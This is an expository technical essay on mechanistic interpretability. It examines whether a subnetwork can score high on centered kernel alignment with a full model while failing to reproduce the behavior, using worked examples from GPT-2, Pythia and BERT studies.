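# Can a subnetwork score high on representational similarity without implementing the behavior?

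## Subnetworks, behavior and the similarity score

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of machine learning research that tries to explain a trained neural network's behavior through its internal parts. Researchers in this field often make circuit claims, which propose that a small subset of the network's components, called a subnetwork or circuit, implements one particular behavior of the complete network, called the full model. They can gather evidence for such a claim by running the subnetwork with everything else switched off and checking its output. They can also measure how closely the subnetwork's activations, the numbers its components compute on the way to an output, resemble those of the full model on the same inputs. A common measure of this resemblance is centered kernel alignment (CKA), which ranges from 0 to 1.

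A high CKA can suggest that the subnetwork does what the full model does. Testing this requires exact definitions of CKA and behavioral agreement, and a behavior on which to measure both.

### Components and the residual stream

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, work on text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers whose length the architecture fixes (768 in GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019 that interpretability researchers have studied more than almost any other). Components in successive layers then add further vectors to it. The running sum is the residual stream. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write the step from one layer to the next as

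rᵢ = rᵢ₋₁ + aᵢ + mᵢ

Here r₀ is the token's initial vector, aᵢ is the output of layer i's attention heads, and mᵢ is the output of that layer's MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small feed-forward network that processes each position separately. Attention heads move information between positions. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each.

Every component takes its input from the residual stream through a linear map and adds its output back through another. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself and keeps what one component adds until another cancels it. After the last layer, the model rescales the vector at the final position and multiplies it by a matrix of readout weights. This gives every token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit, and a higher logit means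 a more probable next token.

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "Mary and John went to the shop; John gave a drink to", where the natural next word is "Mary". They call this task indirect object identification, and most later work on circuits has used it as a test case. They measured the behavior by the logit difference, which for this prompt is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Over 100,000 generated sentences, GPT-2 small had a mean logit difference of 3.56 and ranked the correct name above the other one 99.3% of the time. A difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

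Because the readout is linear, the logit difference depends only on the inner product of the final, rescaled vector with one direction, the readout weights for "Mary" minus those for "John". The component of the vector orthogonal to this direction can affect other predictions but not the choice between these two names.

Wang and colleagues traced the behavior to 26 attention heads that together find the names in the sentence, drop any name that occurs twice, and output the remaining one. Some heads detect that "John" has already appeared. Others use this signal to turn attention away from "John", and a last group, the name mover heads, copies the remaining name into the final position. The circuit makes up 1.1% of the total when each head is counted separately at each token position.

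### Running a subnetwork alone

M denotes the full model and C a subnetwork. Wang and colleagues treat the model as a graph whose nodes are components and whose edges carry one component's output to another, so a subnetwork is a subgraph. Researchers choose how finely to divide the model. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) lists neurons, attention heads and convolution filters among the possible units. Wang and colleagues chose attention heads at particular token positions and left the MLPs, embeddings and normalization steps unchanged. Their subnetwork of 26 heads therefore shares those components with the full model.

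Researchers can't run such a subnetwork on its own, because later components need an input from every earlier one. Instead, they run the full model and replace the output of each component outside C with a value that carries no information about the current prompt. This is called ablation, and C(x) is the output of the altered run on input x. The replacement value can come from several sources, and the choice changes what the test measures.

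Zero ablation sets a component's output to zero, which is the simplest option but a rough one. Wang and colleagues point out that zero is an arbitrary value, and that later components may rely on an earlier component's average output as, in effect, a constant. Removing that constant can break computations unrelated to the behavior under study, and zero ablation gave noisy results in their experiments.

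Mean ablation replaces the component's output with its average over a set of reference prompts. The average keeps whatever is the same across those prompts and removes whatever varies, so the prompts must be chosen carefully. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with the same grammar as the one about Mary and John but with three unrelated names, so nothing identified a correct answer. If they had used sentences like the original, in which one name always occurs twice, the average would have kept the information that a name was repeated. They also averaged separately for each sentence template, which preserves the grammatical role of each position.

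Resample ablation replaces the component's output with its output on one other prompt, for example "Gary and Nora went to the shop; Naomi gave a drink to". Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, favor such replacements because the network really produces each inserted value on some input. If the other prompt has a different correct answer, the components outside the subnetwork push toward the wrong name, and the subnetwork has to overcome them. Zero, mean and resample ablation remain the standard tools. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, an overview from November 2026, lists all three for finding circuits, but uses the name "interchange ablation" for resampling.

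*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) examines a tiny transformer that outputs, at each position, the proportion of characters so far that are an "x". One connection in it supplies a later attention head with only the token positions. Those positions are the same for every input, so resample ablation replaces the signal with an identical one and the connection looks dispensable. Zero ablation removes the signal, and the model fails. Whether the connection belongs to the circuit depends on whether working out the positions is part of the task. The Mary and John prompt raises the same issue. Zero ablation tests whether the subnetwork can produce a name there at all, whereas mean ablation assumes that a name comes next and tests only which one.

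Researchers can also ablate edges instead of nodes. Overwriting a node changes what every later component receives from it, while overwriting an edge changes what only one of those components receives. Edge ablation is therefore the more exact test if the circuit claim is about connections.

### The faithfulness ratio

With a way to run C, one can ask how much of the behavior it reproduces. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, call a circuit faithful if one can ablate every connection outside it without changing the model's behavior on the task. Faithfulness in practice is a matter of degree, and Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, put a number on it:

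f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

The metric m, which is the logit difference in the running example, is averaged over a set of prompts. The empty circuit, ∅, is the model with every component ablated. A ratio of 0 means that the subnetwork has the same average as the fully ablated model, and a ratio of 1 means that it matches the full model's average.

The figures from Wang and colleagues serve for a worked case. The full model has m(M) = 3.56. The circuit falls short of it by 0.46, so m(C) = 3.10, and they report this as 87% of the model's performance without subtracting a baseline. The ratio also needs m(∅). With all heads mean-ablated, no information about the names reaches the final position, and since the sentences assign the names at random the average logit difference should lie near zero. Suppose it is 0.10. Then

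f(C) = (3.10 − 0.10) / (3.56 − 0.10) = 3.00 / 3.46 ≈ 0.87

The baseline hardly matters here, but it matters a good deal for behaviors where the ablated model already leans toward the right answer. Had the empty circuit scored 2.00, the same subnetwork would have had a ratio of 1.10 / 1.56, or about 0.71. A subnetwork that contributed nothing would still have reached 56% of the full model's raw score, and subtracting the baseline correctly brings that down to 0. Marks and colleagues describe the empty circuit as the model's prior performance, when it has information about the task but none about the specific input.

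The ratio can fall below 0 or rise above 1. Wang and colleagues found heads in GPT-2 small that lower the logit of the correct name, and a subnetwork without them can score higher than the full model. With m(C) = 4.00, the ratio in the running example would be 3.90 / 3.46, or 1.13. Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) explain ratios above 1 this way in *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition*. A negative ratio means that the subnetwork does worse than the empty circuit, which in the running example would usually mean that it prefers "John". A faithful subnetwork therefore has a ratio close to 1, and a ratio of 1.5 is as far from reproducing the model as a ratio of 0.5.

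Interpreting the ratio requires a description of the run that produced it, because the score depends on how the ablation is done. Miller and colleagues took the circuit that Wang and colleagues had scored at 87% and varied the ablation in ways that all seemed reasonable, and some variants gave scores above 100% or below 0%. The ratio also measures only sufficiency, meaning whether the subnetwork can produce the behavior without the rest of the network. Testing necessity, or whether the behavior disappears when the subnetwork is removed, takes a separate run. Like the ratio, other measures of faithfulness are all computed from the output. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), for example, uses the divergence between the two runs' output probabilities.

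### Centered kernel alignment

*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith et al., 2019) introduced CKA as a way to compare two representations. A representation is the table of activations at one site in the network, such as the residual stream at the last token after layer 9. Running the full model on n prompts and stacking the vectors recorded at that site gives a matrix X, with one row per prompt and one column for each number in the vector. Running the subnetwork on the same prompts in the same order and recording the same site gives the second matrix, Y.

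The calculation begins with centering. From each column one subtracts its mean, so that every activation becomes a deviation from the average over the prompts. The next step sets the individual neurons aside and looks at how the prompts relate to one another. For every pair of prompts one takes the inner product of their two centered rows, which is large and positive if the prompts deviate from the average in the same direction and negative if they deviate in opposite ones. The results fill an n-by-n table, the Gram matrix. There is one for each run:

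K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ

Finally one compares the two tables. Multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the products gives their overlap, ⟨K, L⟩. Dividing by the sizes of the tables removes the effect of overall scale:

CKA(X, Y) = ⟨K, L⟩ / (‖K‖ ‖L‖), where ‖K‖ = √⟨K, K⟩

The score is the cosine of the angle between the two tables when each is treated as a single long vector, as *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) notes. It is 1 when the tables are proportional and 0 when no direction in one representation correlates with any direction in the other.

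Three prompts and a site with only one neuron are enough to see the arithmetic. Say the neuron's activations are 5, 4 and 3 in the full model and 2, 0 and 1 in the subnetwork. After centering they are (1, 0, −1) and (1, −1, 0). The Gram matrices are

| | K, full model | L, subnetwork |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 1, 0, −1 | 1, −1, 0 |
| Prompt 2 | 0, 0, 0 | −1, 1, 0 |
| Prompt 3 | −1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |

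Only the top left entry is nonzero in both tables, so the overlap is 1. Each table has four nonzero entries, each with absolute value 1, so its size is √4 = 2. CKA is therefore 1 / (2 × 2) = 0.25. The ordinary correlation between the two lists of activations is 0.5. When each side has a single neuron, linear CKA is always the square of this correlation.

The "kernel" in CKA is the rule for comparing two prompts. The linear kernel is the inner product, and CKA below means the linear version unless stated otherwise. Kornblith and colleagues also tried a kernel based on distances and got similar results in most of their experiments. They define the index through the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, a statistic for testing whether two sets of variables depend on each other. For the linear kernel, that statistic is ⟨K, L⟩ divided by (n − 1)², and the constant cancels in the ratio. The overlap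 ⟨K, L⟩ also equals ‖YᵀX‖², the sum of squared inner products between every column of X and every column of Y, so comparing how two runs arrange the prompts is equivalent to adding up the squared covariances between each neuron in one run and each neuron in the other. Neha Verma works through the algebra line by line in *Centered Kernel Alignment (CKA) in Detail*.

A further way to write CKA shows which parts of a representation decide the score. Any centered representation has principal directions, a set of perpendicular directions in activation space ordered by how much the activations vary along them. For the full model, let uᵢ be the list of the n prompts' positions along the i-th direction, scaled to length 1, and let λᵢ be the sum of the squared positions before scaling, which is n − 1 times the variance along that direction. These are the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of K. Let vⱼ and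 μⱼ be the same quantities for the subnetwork. Kornblith and colleagues show that

CKA = Σᵢ Σⱼ λᵢ μⱼ (uᵢ · vⱼ)² / (√(Σᵢ λᵢ²) √(Σⱼ μⱼ²))

The factor (uᵢ · vⱼ)² is 1 if two directions spread the prompts out in the same pattern and 0 if their patterns are uncorrelated. In the example with one neuron, each side has one direction, both eigenvalues are 2, and the factor is 0.25, so the formula gives 0.25 again.

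A direction that both runs share with the same variance, its eigenvalue λᵢ, adds λᵢ² to the numerator, so each direction is weighted by the square of its variance. If the prompts have three times the standard deviation along one direction as along another, the first has nine times the variance and 81 times the weight. If a representation had only those two directions and both runs shared them exactly, the larger one would supply almost 99% of the score. Kornblith and colleagues wanted large directions to dominate because these are the ones that recur in networks trained separately on the same data.

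### What CKA leaves out

Some changes to Y do not affect the score. Rotating the representation or reordering its neurons preserves every inner product between prompts, so the Gram matrix and CKA stay the same. Multiplying all activations by one positive number scales the Gram matrix, but the normalization removes the scaling. Centering removes any constant vector that one run adds to every prompt's activations.

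This is what an index should do for Kornblith and colleagues' purpose, which was to compare networks trained from different random starting points. There is no reason to expect the twelfth neuron of one such network to correspond to the twelfth neuron of another. Elhage and colleagues make the related observation that rotating the residual stream would not change a model's behavior if every weight matrix that interacts with it were also rotated.

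A subnetwork's run does not meet that condition, because it uses the full model's weights, which do not adjust when the activations change. Suppose that Y were X with every sign reversed. The Gram matrices would be identical and CKA would be exactly 1, but a linear readout that favored "Mary" on X would favor "John" on Y. Ablating a few heads is unlikely to reverse every sign, but it can more easily produce a constant shift. Zero-ablating a component whose output is the same for every prompt subtracts one fixed vector from the residual stream. This leaves CKA at that point unchanged but can change the logits of both names. The definition of CKA alone therefore doesn't show that a subnetwork with a high score implements the behavior. If high CKA is good evidence of faithfulness, that must be because of how ablated subnetworks turn out in practice.

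CKA is computed only from X and Y. It doesn't use the logits, the readout weights that turn the final activations into logits, or the fact that "Mary" is the correct answer. The weights in the spectral formula come from variance across the chosen prompts, while the direction that determines the choice between "Mary" and "John" comes from the readout matrix, and the definition of CKA doesn't connect the two. Unless the site is at the end of the network, CKA also doesn't account for what later layers do with the activations.

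Other similarity indices start from the same two matrices. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) also builds a table of similarities between inputs for each network, but it often uses correlations or cosines where CKA uses inner products (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024, *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*). Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds pairs of neuron combinations, one from each representation, that correlate best, and gives each pair equal weight regardless of its variance. Procrustes analysis rotates one representation to match the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining distance.

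A similarity score and a behavior can disagree in two ways. Two networks can behave alike and still have a low CKA, and much of the published criticism of the index concerns such cases. They make a low score hard to interpret, but they don't show whether a high score is evidence of shared behavior. A circuit claim that rests on a high score can fail in the opposite way, if the activations are similar but the subnetwork doesn't produce the behavior. In the running example, X would come from GPT-2 small completing sentences about Mary and John, Y from a proposed handful of heads with the rest ablated, and f(C) from the logits of that same ablated run. Does a high CKA between the two runs imply a faithfulness ratio close to 1?

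## Why a high score is offered as evidence for a circuit

A faithfulness ratio close to 1 means that a subnetwork nearly matches the full model's average output, but the subnetwork may compute that output differently. Because a circuit claim is about how the full model works, researchers have a reason to compare activations too. If the subnetwork's residual stream after layer 9 separates the prompts almost exactly as the full model's does, the later layers receive almost their usual input, and researchers can reasonably expect almost the usual output. They can also compute CKA at every layer without labels or a choice of output metric, so a drop in the score could help them find where a subnetwork departs from the model. Some researchers trust CKA enough to train on it, as in circuit distillation, where a small model learns to imitate a circuit in a larger one by raising the CKA between them.

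### Matching layers across training runs

Much of CKA's reputation comes from a test with a known right answer. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten convolutional networks, a standard design for classifying images, to sort small photographs into ten classes. The networks differed only in their random starting weights. For each layer of one network, they looked for the most similar layer in another. If a similarity index works, the best match should be the layer at the same depth, which a random guess would find about one time in ten.

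| Index | Correct layer found |
|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 99.3% |
| CKA with a distance-based kernel | 80.6–99.3% |
| Linear regression from one layer to the other | 45.4% |
| Linear CKA without the normalization | 22.2% |
| CCA after dropping low-variance directions | 9.9–15.1% |
| CCA with a weighted average of the correlations | 11.1% |
| CCA | 1.4–10.6% |

The ranges cover different kernel widths and different ways of averaging the correlations. CCA did so badly because it ignores variance, and the networks had only their higher-variance directions in common. In the last hidden layer, two networks shared about ten dimensions, the same as the number of classes. This is encouraging for using CKA on circuits, since it suggests that the directions with the most weight in the score are also the ones a trained network uses for its task.

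Another experiment by Kornblith and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They made a network eight times deeper than it needed to be and found, using CKA, that more than half of its layers were very similar to the last one. They then trained a linear classifier on each layer's activations. Its accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network, so the layers that looked redundant by CKA also added nothing the classifier could use.

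Linear CKA's advantage over other indices was smaller in transformers, the architecture used in most circuit research. Every index matched layers better than chance there, and a version of CCA did slightly better than linear CKA. The test on photographs also differs from testing a circuit claim. All ten networks could classify the photographs, so none could score high while failing at the task. The right layer also only had to score higher than the other layers of the same network, whereas a researcher with a single proposed subnetwork has one score, say 0.95, and has to decide whether it is high enough.

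### Average agreement between readouts

CKA is also connected in theory to what a network can do with its activations. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, start with linear readouts because a layer can easily use information that a linear readout can extract from the layer before it. They define a task as a list z of target values, one for each input. For the sentences about Mary and John, the target could be +1 when the first name is the correct answer and −1 when the second is.

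For the full model's centered activations X, the best readout weights w are those that maximize

(1/n) zᵀXw − (b/2) ‖w‖²

The first term rewards a readout Xw that lines up with the targets, and the second penalizes large weights, with b setting the size of the penalty. Setting the derivative to zero gives w = Xᵀz / (nb). The readout itself is then XXᵀz / (nb), or Kz / (nb), where K is the Gram matrix from the definition of CKA. The same steps for the subnetwork's activations give Lz / (nb). The inner product of the two readouts measures how far they agree:

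agreement on task z = zᵀKLz / (nb)²

If the task varies at random, with target values that have variance 1 and are uncorrelated across prompts, the average of zᵀKLz is the trace of KL. This trace equals ⟨K, L⟩, the overlap in the numerator of CKA. Normalizing by the same quantity for each representation compared with itself cancels the constants and gives CKA. A high CKA therefore means that, averaged over many tasks, the best readouts from the subnetwork's and the full model's activations agree.

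This is the best theoretical argument for the practice, since it turns a statement about geometry into one about usable information. But a circuit claim concerns one task, and an average can be high when the agreement on that task is zero. Suppose that the full model's activations vary equally along 20 perpendicular directions, and that one of these separates the prompts by their correct answer. The subnetwork reproduces the other 19 exactly and is constant along this one. Each shared direction contributes equally to the overlap, so

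CKA = 19 / (√20 × √19) = √(19/20) ≈ 0.975

For the task that corresponds to the missing direction, Lz is zero. The best possible readout from the subnetwork gives the same value for every prompt, so nothing downstream of this site can recover the answer from the subnetwork. All directions in this example have equal variance and no prompts are unusual, so the loss disappears in the average only because it affects one task in 20.

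Harvey and colleagues also show that, among tasks of a fixed size, the best and worst agreement are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of (KL + LK)/2. The smallest can be negative, which means that the two readouts tend to move in opposite directions on the worst task. This happens in the earlier example with three prompts and one neuron when the targets are 0, 1 and −1. The readouts are then proportional to (1, 0, −1) for the full model and (−1, 1, 0) for the subnetwork, and the inner product of these vectors is −1. The agreement in that example is still positive when averaged over all tasks.

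The tasks in the average are also arbitrary lists of numbers, not a sample of what a language model does, and most of them would correspond to no describable property of the prompts. Someone interested in one behavior could instead fix z to match it and compute the agreement for that task alone, as Harvey and colleagues suggest for comparisons with a specific hypothesis. Even this wouldn't test the behavior, because the framework fits a new readout to each representation. If a subnetwork reverses every sign, as in the earlier case, the fitted readout reverses too, and the agreement is perfect even though the model's own readout gives the wrong name. High agreement on the right task shows that the answer is present in the activations in linear form, which is necessary for some circuit claims but doesn't establish that the model outputs it.

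### A cutoff of 0.9

Mechanistic Validity's *E04 — Centered Kernel Alignment*, an entry in an online framework for assessing circuits, recommends comparing the full model's representations with those of the ablated circuit to see how much of the model's structure the circuit accounts for. By its rule of thumb, a score above 0.9 means that the circuit "preserves nearly all representational structure", and a score below 0.5 means that the ablation has destroyed a significant part of it.

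The entry also states that such a comparison doesn't show whether the preserved structure matters for the task. In the example with 20 equal directions, a subnetwork could lose any three and still pass this cutoff, with a score of √(17/20), or 0.92. It would keep "nearly all" of the structure, but the three lost directions could be the ones the circuit claim is about.

Mechanistic Validity advises combining CKA with RSA to settle relevance. But if both of RSA's similarity tables come from the networks' activations, RSA averages over the same mixture of relevant and irrelevant differences between prompts as CKA does. It would be more informative to build one table from the task's labels, so that prompts with the same correct answer count as similar. The cutoffs of 0.9 and 0.5 also lack a null baseline. Without scores from subnetworks known not to implement the behavior, we can't tell how unusual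 a score of 0.9 is.

### Seventy-five copying circuits

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, by Alireza Bayat Makou and colleagues, reports the most extensive measurements on real circuits. It covers a copying task in five models from Pythia, a family of openly available language models, with sizes from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt is a sequence of unrelated words: five words, a target word, ten distractors, and the first five words again. The model should then predict the target, as it would predict D after "A B C D … A B C".

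The researchers tested whether models copy rare and common words with different circuits. They drew words from four bands of frequency in the training data, plus a control mixture, and made three independent sets of prompts for each of these five conditions. They ran ACDC on every prompt set in each of five models, which gave 75 circuits. ACDC is an automated method that checks each connection between components and removes it if resample ablation changes the output by less than a threshold. The circuits for different bands had different connections but worked almost as well on one another's prompts, so the researchers concluded that they all implement the same computation.

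The study used CKA as one of several checks on whether restricting a model to its circuit had changed the residual stream. The table shows the circuits' average accuracy beside their median CKA with the full model.

| Model | Connections kept | Full model's accuracy | Circuit's accuracy | Median CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 30.9% | 49.4% | 41.7% | at least 0.98 |
| Pythia-160M | 12.3% | 95.9% | 92.2% | at least 0.98 |
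| Pythia-410M | 4.4% | 98.8% | 96.4% | at least 0.98 |
| Pythia-1B | 9.1% | 98.7% | 93.1% | at least 0.98 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2.8% | 97.9% | 87.9% | 0.93 |

These circuits are also good by other standards. Each was more accurate than any of 100 random subgraphs with the same number of connections. Removing a circuit from the model reduced accuracy to zero in 69 of the 75 cases, and to less than half a percent in the other six. So when a circuit implements the behavior, its CKA with the full model is usually very high, even if the circuit keeps only a few percent of the connections. A low score would have been a reason to doubt these circuits.

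Within the set, however, CKA doesn't follow accuracy closely. The circuits in the 70M model kept the smallest share of their model's accuracy, 84%, and had a median CKA of at least 0.98. Those in the 1.4B model kept 90% and had a median of 0.93. The 1.4B model's circuits for common words had a CKA of only about 0.88, but they kept 90% and 92% of the full model's accuracy in the two most frequent of the four word-frequency bands, while the circuits for the rarest band kept 83%. These differences are modest and come from a few circuits, but they don't support using CKA to rank one working circuit above another.

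Bayat Makou and colleagues report one strong association between CKA and behavior. When they compared frequency bands, the CKA of the early residual stream had a correlation of 0.895 with how well circuits transferred between bands. This figure pools all five models, and pooling can be misleading. In the same study, 40 of 64 correlations between representational and functional measures reversed sign within individual models. Differences between small and large models could account for much of the 0.895.

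### The missing comparison

All 75 circuits came from a method that keeps the output close to the full model's, so the results show what CKA scores working subnetworks get. The value of a high score as evidence also depends on how often subnetworks that don't work get one. Suppose that half of all proposed circuits are faithful and that every faithful one scores above 0.9. If one in ten of the unfaithful ones also does, a circuit that scores above 0.9 has a 91% chance of being faithful. If eight in ten do, the chance is 56%, only slightly higher than the 50% chance without the score.

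*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* includes subgraphs that could have supplied the second figure. The researchers also ran EAP-IG, a faster method that uses gradients to estimate each connection's importance and keeps the highest-ranked ones. It can select connections that matter individually but don't form a complete path from input to output. At the same size as the ACDC circuits, the EAP-IG subgraphs reached only 2–15% of the full model's accuracy in the four larger models. The researchers tested ten sizes, up to five times as large as the ACDC circuits, and the larger subgraphs recovered much of the accuracy. In the 1.4B model, accuracy rose from 2% at the original size to 60% at the largest. CKA scores for these subgraphs would have shown whether CKA rises with the behavior or is already high before the behavior appears.

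A second group of failing subnetworks is closer to the working circuits. The researchers took the connections that appeared in the circuits for all five conditions and ran this shared core alone. Its accuracy ranged from 0.12 to 0.62 across models. The lowest accuracy was in the 1.4B model, where the complete circuits reached 0.88. The core is a particularly hard test for a similarity score because all of its connections belong to working circuits.

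The study reports no CKA scores for the EAP-IG subgraphs, the shared core or the random subgraphs. An appendix describes the core as preserving the full model's geometry, but the section it cites for this reports measurements of the complete circuits, not the core. The study therefore lacks the decisive comparison between the scores of subnetworks that copy and those of subnetworks that don't.

Bayat Makou and colleagues did compare the core with the complete circuits by another measure. They applied the model's final readout to the residual stream after each layer and tracked the probability of the correct word. The curves for the core and the complete circuits correlated at 0.99 or more in every model, including the 1.4B model, where the core is right only 12% of the time. At face value, this is a near-maximum similarity score for a subnetwork that mostly fails. But the core's final probability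 in that model was still 72% of the complete circuit's, which is hard to reconcile with such low accuracy. This may be because the curves come from a more permissive run, which keeps every outgoing connection of each component in the core. The core's accuracy in the 1.4B model is 97% in that kind of run. The example is suggestive, but it can't replace the missing CKA scores.

### Pruned networks

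Some evidence about failing networks comes from pruning, in which engineers remove parts of a trained network to reduce the compute it needs. A pruned network is a subnetwork in a broad sense, and researchers can measure its CKA with the original as its accuracy declines.

One pruning result favors the index. *Pruning Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) describes a procedure that repeatedly removes either a whole layer or a set of filters, the units of a convolutional network. At each step it chooses between the two using the CKA between each candidate subnetwork and its parent. When the choice was made at random instead, accuracy began to fall after 55.83% of the arithmetic operations had been removed in one image classifier and 69.64% in a deeper one. Choosing by CKA allowed more pruning before accuracy fell. The index was useful for deciding which of two candidates to keep, a relative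 judgment like the one in the layer-matching test. This result is weaker evidence about circuits if the network trains further after each removal, as is usual in pruning, because the remaining parts can then learn to compensate, which the parts of a circuit cannot do.

In the other result, pruning reduced both accuracy and similarity, but accuracy often fell much more steeply. In *The Triangle of Similarity*, Sirikova and Chan (2026) pruned a range of image models by removing the weights with the smallest absolute values, regardless of what those weights did. At each level of pruning, they measured accuracy on 2,000 images and CKA with the unpruned model. With 40% of the weights removed, CKA was often still above 0.8, but the accuracy of the vision transformers had dropped sharply.

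They also blended the weights of each original model with those of its pruned version in varying proportions and measured the loss in accuracy. For vision transformers with 40% of their weights pruned, the loss exceeded 40%, yet the average CKA between the original and pruned models was still above 0.7. Sirikova and Chan conclude that a network's function is more brittle than the structure of its representations.

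Comparing the steepness of the two curves is not quite fair, since a CKA of 0.8 doesn't mean that 80% of anything has been preserved. Accuracy also depends on which class scores highest, so a small change in the activations can turn a right answer into a wrong one. But the direction of the result is what matters for circuit claims, because a network can lose much of its accuracy while its CKA stays at a level many readers would call high.

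Scores of 0.7 and 0.8 are below the 0.9 cutoff, so this is not yet a case of a failing subnetwork that would pass as a circuit. An average over layers can also stay high because the early layers have barely changed, even if the score is low in the last layers, where the model forms its answer. Image classification draws on many distinctions at once, whereas the choice between "Mary" and "John" depends on a single direction in the final residual stream. A behavior that narrow could disappear with a much smaller change in CKA.

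## High-variance directions and missing computations

The spectral form of CKA shows how small that change can be. Suppose a subnetwork reproduces the full model's activations along every principal direction except direction k, where its activation is the same for every prompt. Mean-ablating the only components that write to direction k has roughly this effect.

Let S be the sum of the squared eigenvalues of the full model's Gram matrix K. The subnetwork's Gram matrix L has the same eigenvectors and eigenvalues, except for a zero in place of λₖ. The quantities in the definition of CKA are therefore

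⟨K, L⟩ = S − λₖ², ‖K‖ = √S and ‖L‖ = √(S − λₖ²)

and combining them gives

CKA = √(1 − λₖ²/S)

The earlier example with 20 equal directions is a special case, with λₖ²/S = 1/20. If a subnetwork loses several directions, the sum of their squared eigenvalues replaces λₖ².

### A missing answer and a score of 0.99995

In a hypothetical example, the prompts about Mary and John come in two sentence templates, and each template occurs equally often with each correct answer. At the chosen site, one direction separates the templates, with an activation of 10 for one and −10 for the other, so its variance is 100. A perpendicular direction separates the answers, with an activation of 1 for "Mary" and −1 for "John", so its variance is 1. Later layers read the name only from the answer direction, which the subnetwork has lost.

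The table shows the Gram matrix entries for one prompt paired with each kind of prompt.

| Paired with a prompt that has | Full model | Subnetwork |
|---|---|---|
| the same template and answer | 101 | 100 |
| the same template, the other answer | 99 | 100 |
| the other template, the same answer | −99 | −100 |
| the other template and answer | −101 | −100 |

Each entry changes by only about 1%. The formula gives

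CKA = √(1 − 1²/(100² + 1²)) = √(10,000/10,001) ≈ 0.99995

The subnetwork's logit difference no longer depends on the correct answer. Its accuracy falls to chance (50%) and its faithfulness ratio is 0, even though its representational similarity score is close to 1.

A subnetwork can score high even if the direction it loses has substantial variance. If the answer direction had 48% as much variance as the template direction, a subnetwork that lost the answer direction would still score just above 0.9, the cutoff that Mechanistic Validity recommends.

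In a real model, the direction that later layers use will rarely be a principal direction, but the conclusion is much the same. Suppose that a subnetwork loses the variation along an arbitrary direction, and let s be the sum of the prompts' squared positions along it. When s is small compared with √S, CKA falls by at most about s²/(2S). The drop in CKA therefore depends on how much the activations vary along the missing direction.

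### Squared and unsquared variances

Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, proved a closely related result. Instead of deleting a direction, they replaced the inputs' positions along it with random noise of the same variance. Resample ablation is closer to this case, since the inserted activations vary about as much as the originals but come from a different prompt. The score is then

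CKA ≈ 1 − λₖ²/S

The proof uses the sum over pairs of directions from the definition of CKA. The noise has the same variance as the activations it replaces, so both representations have the same eigenvalues and the denominator is S. In the numerator, each intact direction matches itself and contributes λᵢ². The noisy direction's pattern across inputs is random, so with many inputs it has almost no correlation with any other pattern and its contribution is close to zero. The deletion formula has a square root because deletion makes L smaller. Noise keeps L the same size, so the square root doesn't appear here.

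Cloos and colleagues compared CKA with normalized Bures similarity, the cosine of the angle between two representations after Procrustes alignment. Its numerator is the sum of the singular values of XᵀY, whereas CKA's is the sum of their squares. A direction that both representations share exactly has singular value λᵢ. The same steps therefore give a similarity of 1 − λₖ/Σλᵢ when direction k is replaced with noise and √(1 − λₖ/Σλᵢ) when it is deleted.

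| What happens to the answer direction | CKA | Normalized Bures similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.99995 | 0.995 |
| Replacement with noise | 0.9999 | 0.990 |

When a direction is lost to noise, the Procrustes-type score drops in proportion to that direction's variance, and CKA drops in proportion to the square of that variance. Cloos and colleagues tested these predictions on five sets of recordings from monkeys' brains by perturbing one principal component at a time, and both scores followed the predicted curves.

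In the example, the linear measure falls about 100 times as far as CKA, but only to 0.995, which is still very high for a subnetwork that has lost the behavior. Weighting the directions more evenly reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

### Deleting components from BERT

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, tested the effect on BERT, a trained language model from Google that produces representations of text for other tasks. Its standard version has 12 layers with 768 neurons each. The researchers took the last layer's activations and deleted principal components, starting with the smallest. To measure function, they trained a linear classifier, or probe, on what remained to distinguish sentences with positive and negative sentiment.

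A deletion counted as detectable once it changed the representation, as measured by the index, more than retraining the network from different random starting weights would. The table includes PWCCA, a version of CCA that gives more weight to neuron combinations that account for more of the representation.

| Index | Components deleted before the change is detectable | Probe accuracy at that point |
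|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

The probe was 80% accurate on the full representation, and chance was 50%. By the time the change in CKA was detectable, only about 23 of the 768 components were left, and the probe had lost more than half of its advantage over chance.

The threshold in this test is lenient for circuit research. A subnetwork uses the full model's own weights, so the threshold doesn't need to allow for different starting weights, and a researcher with a null baseline could treat a much smaller drop as meaningful.

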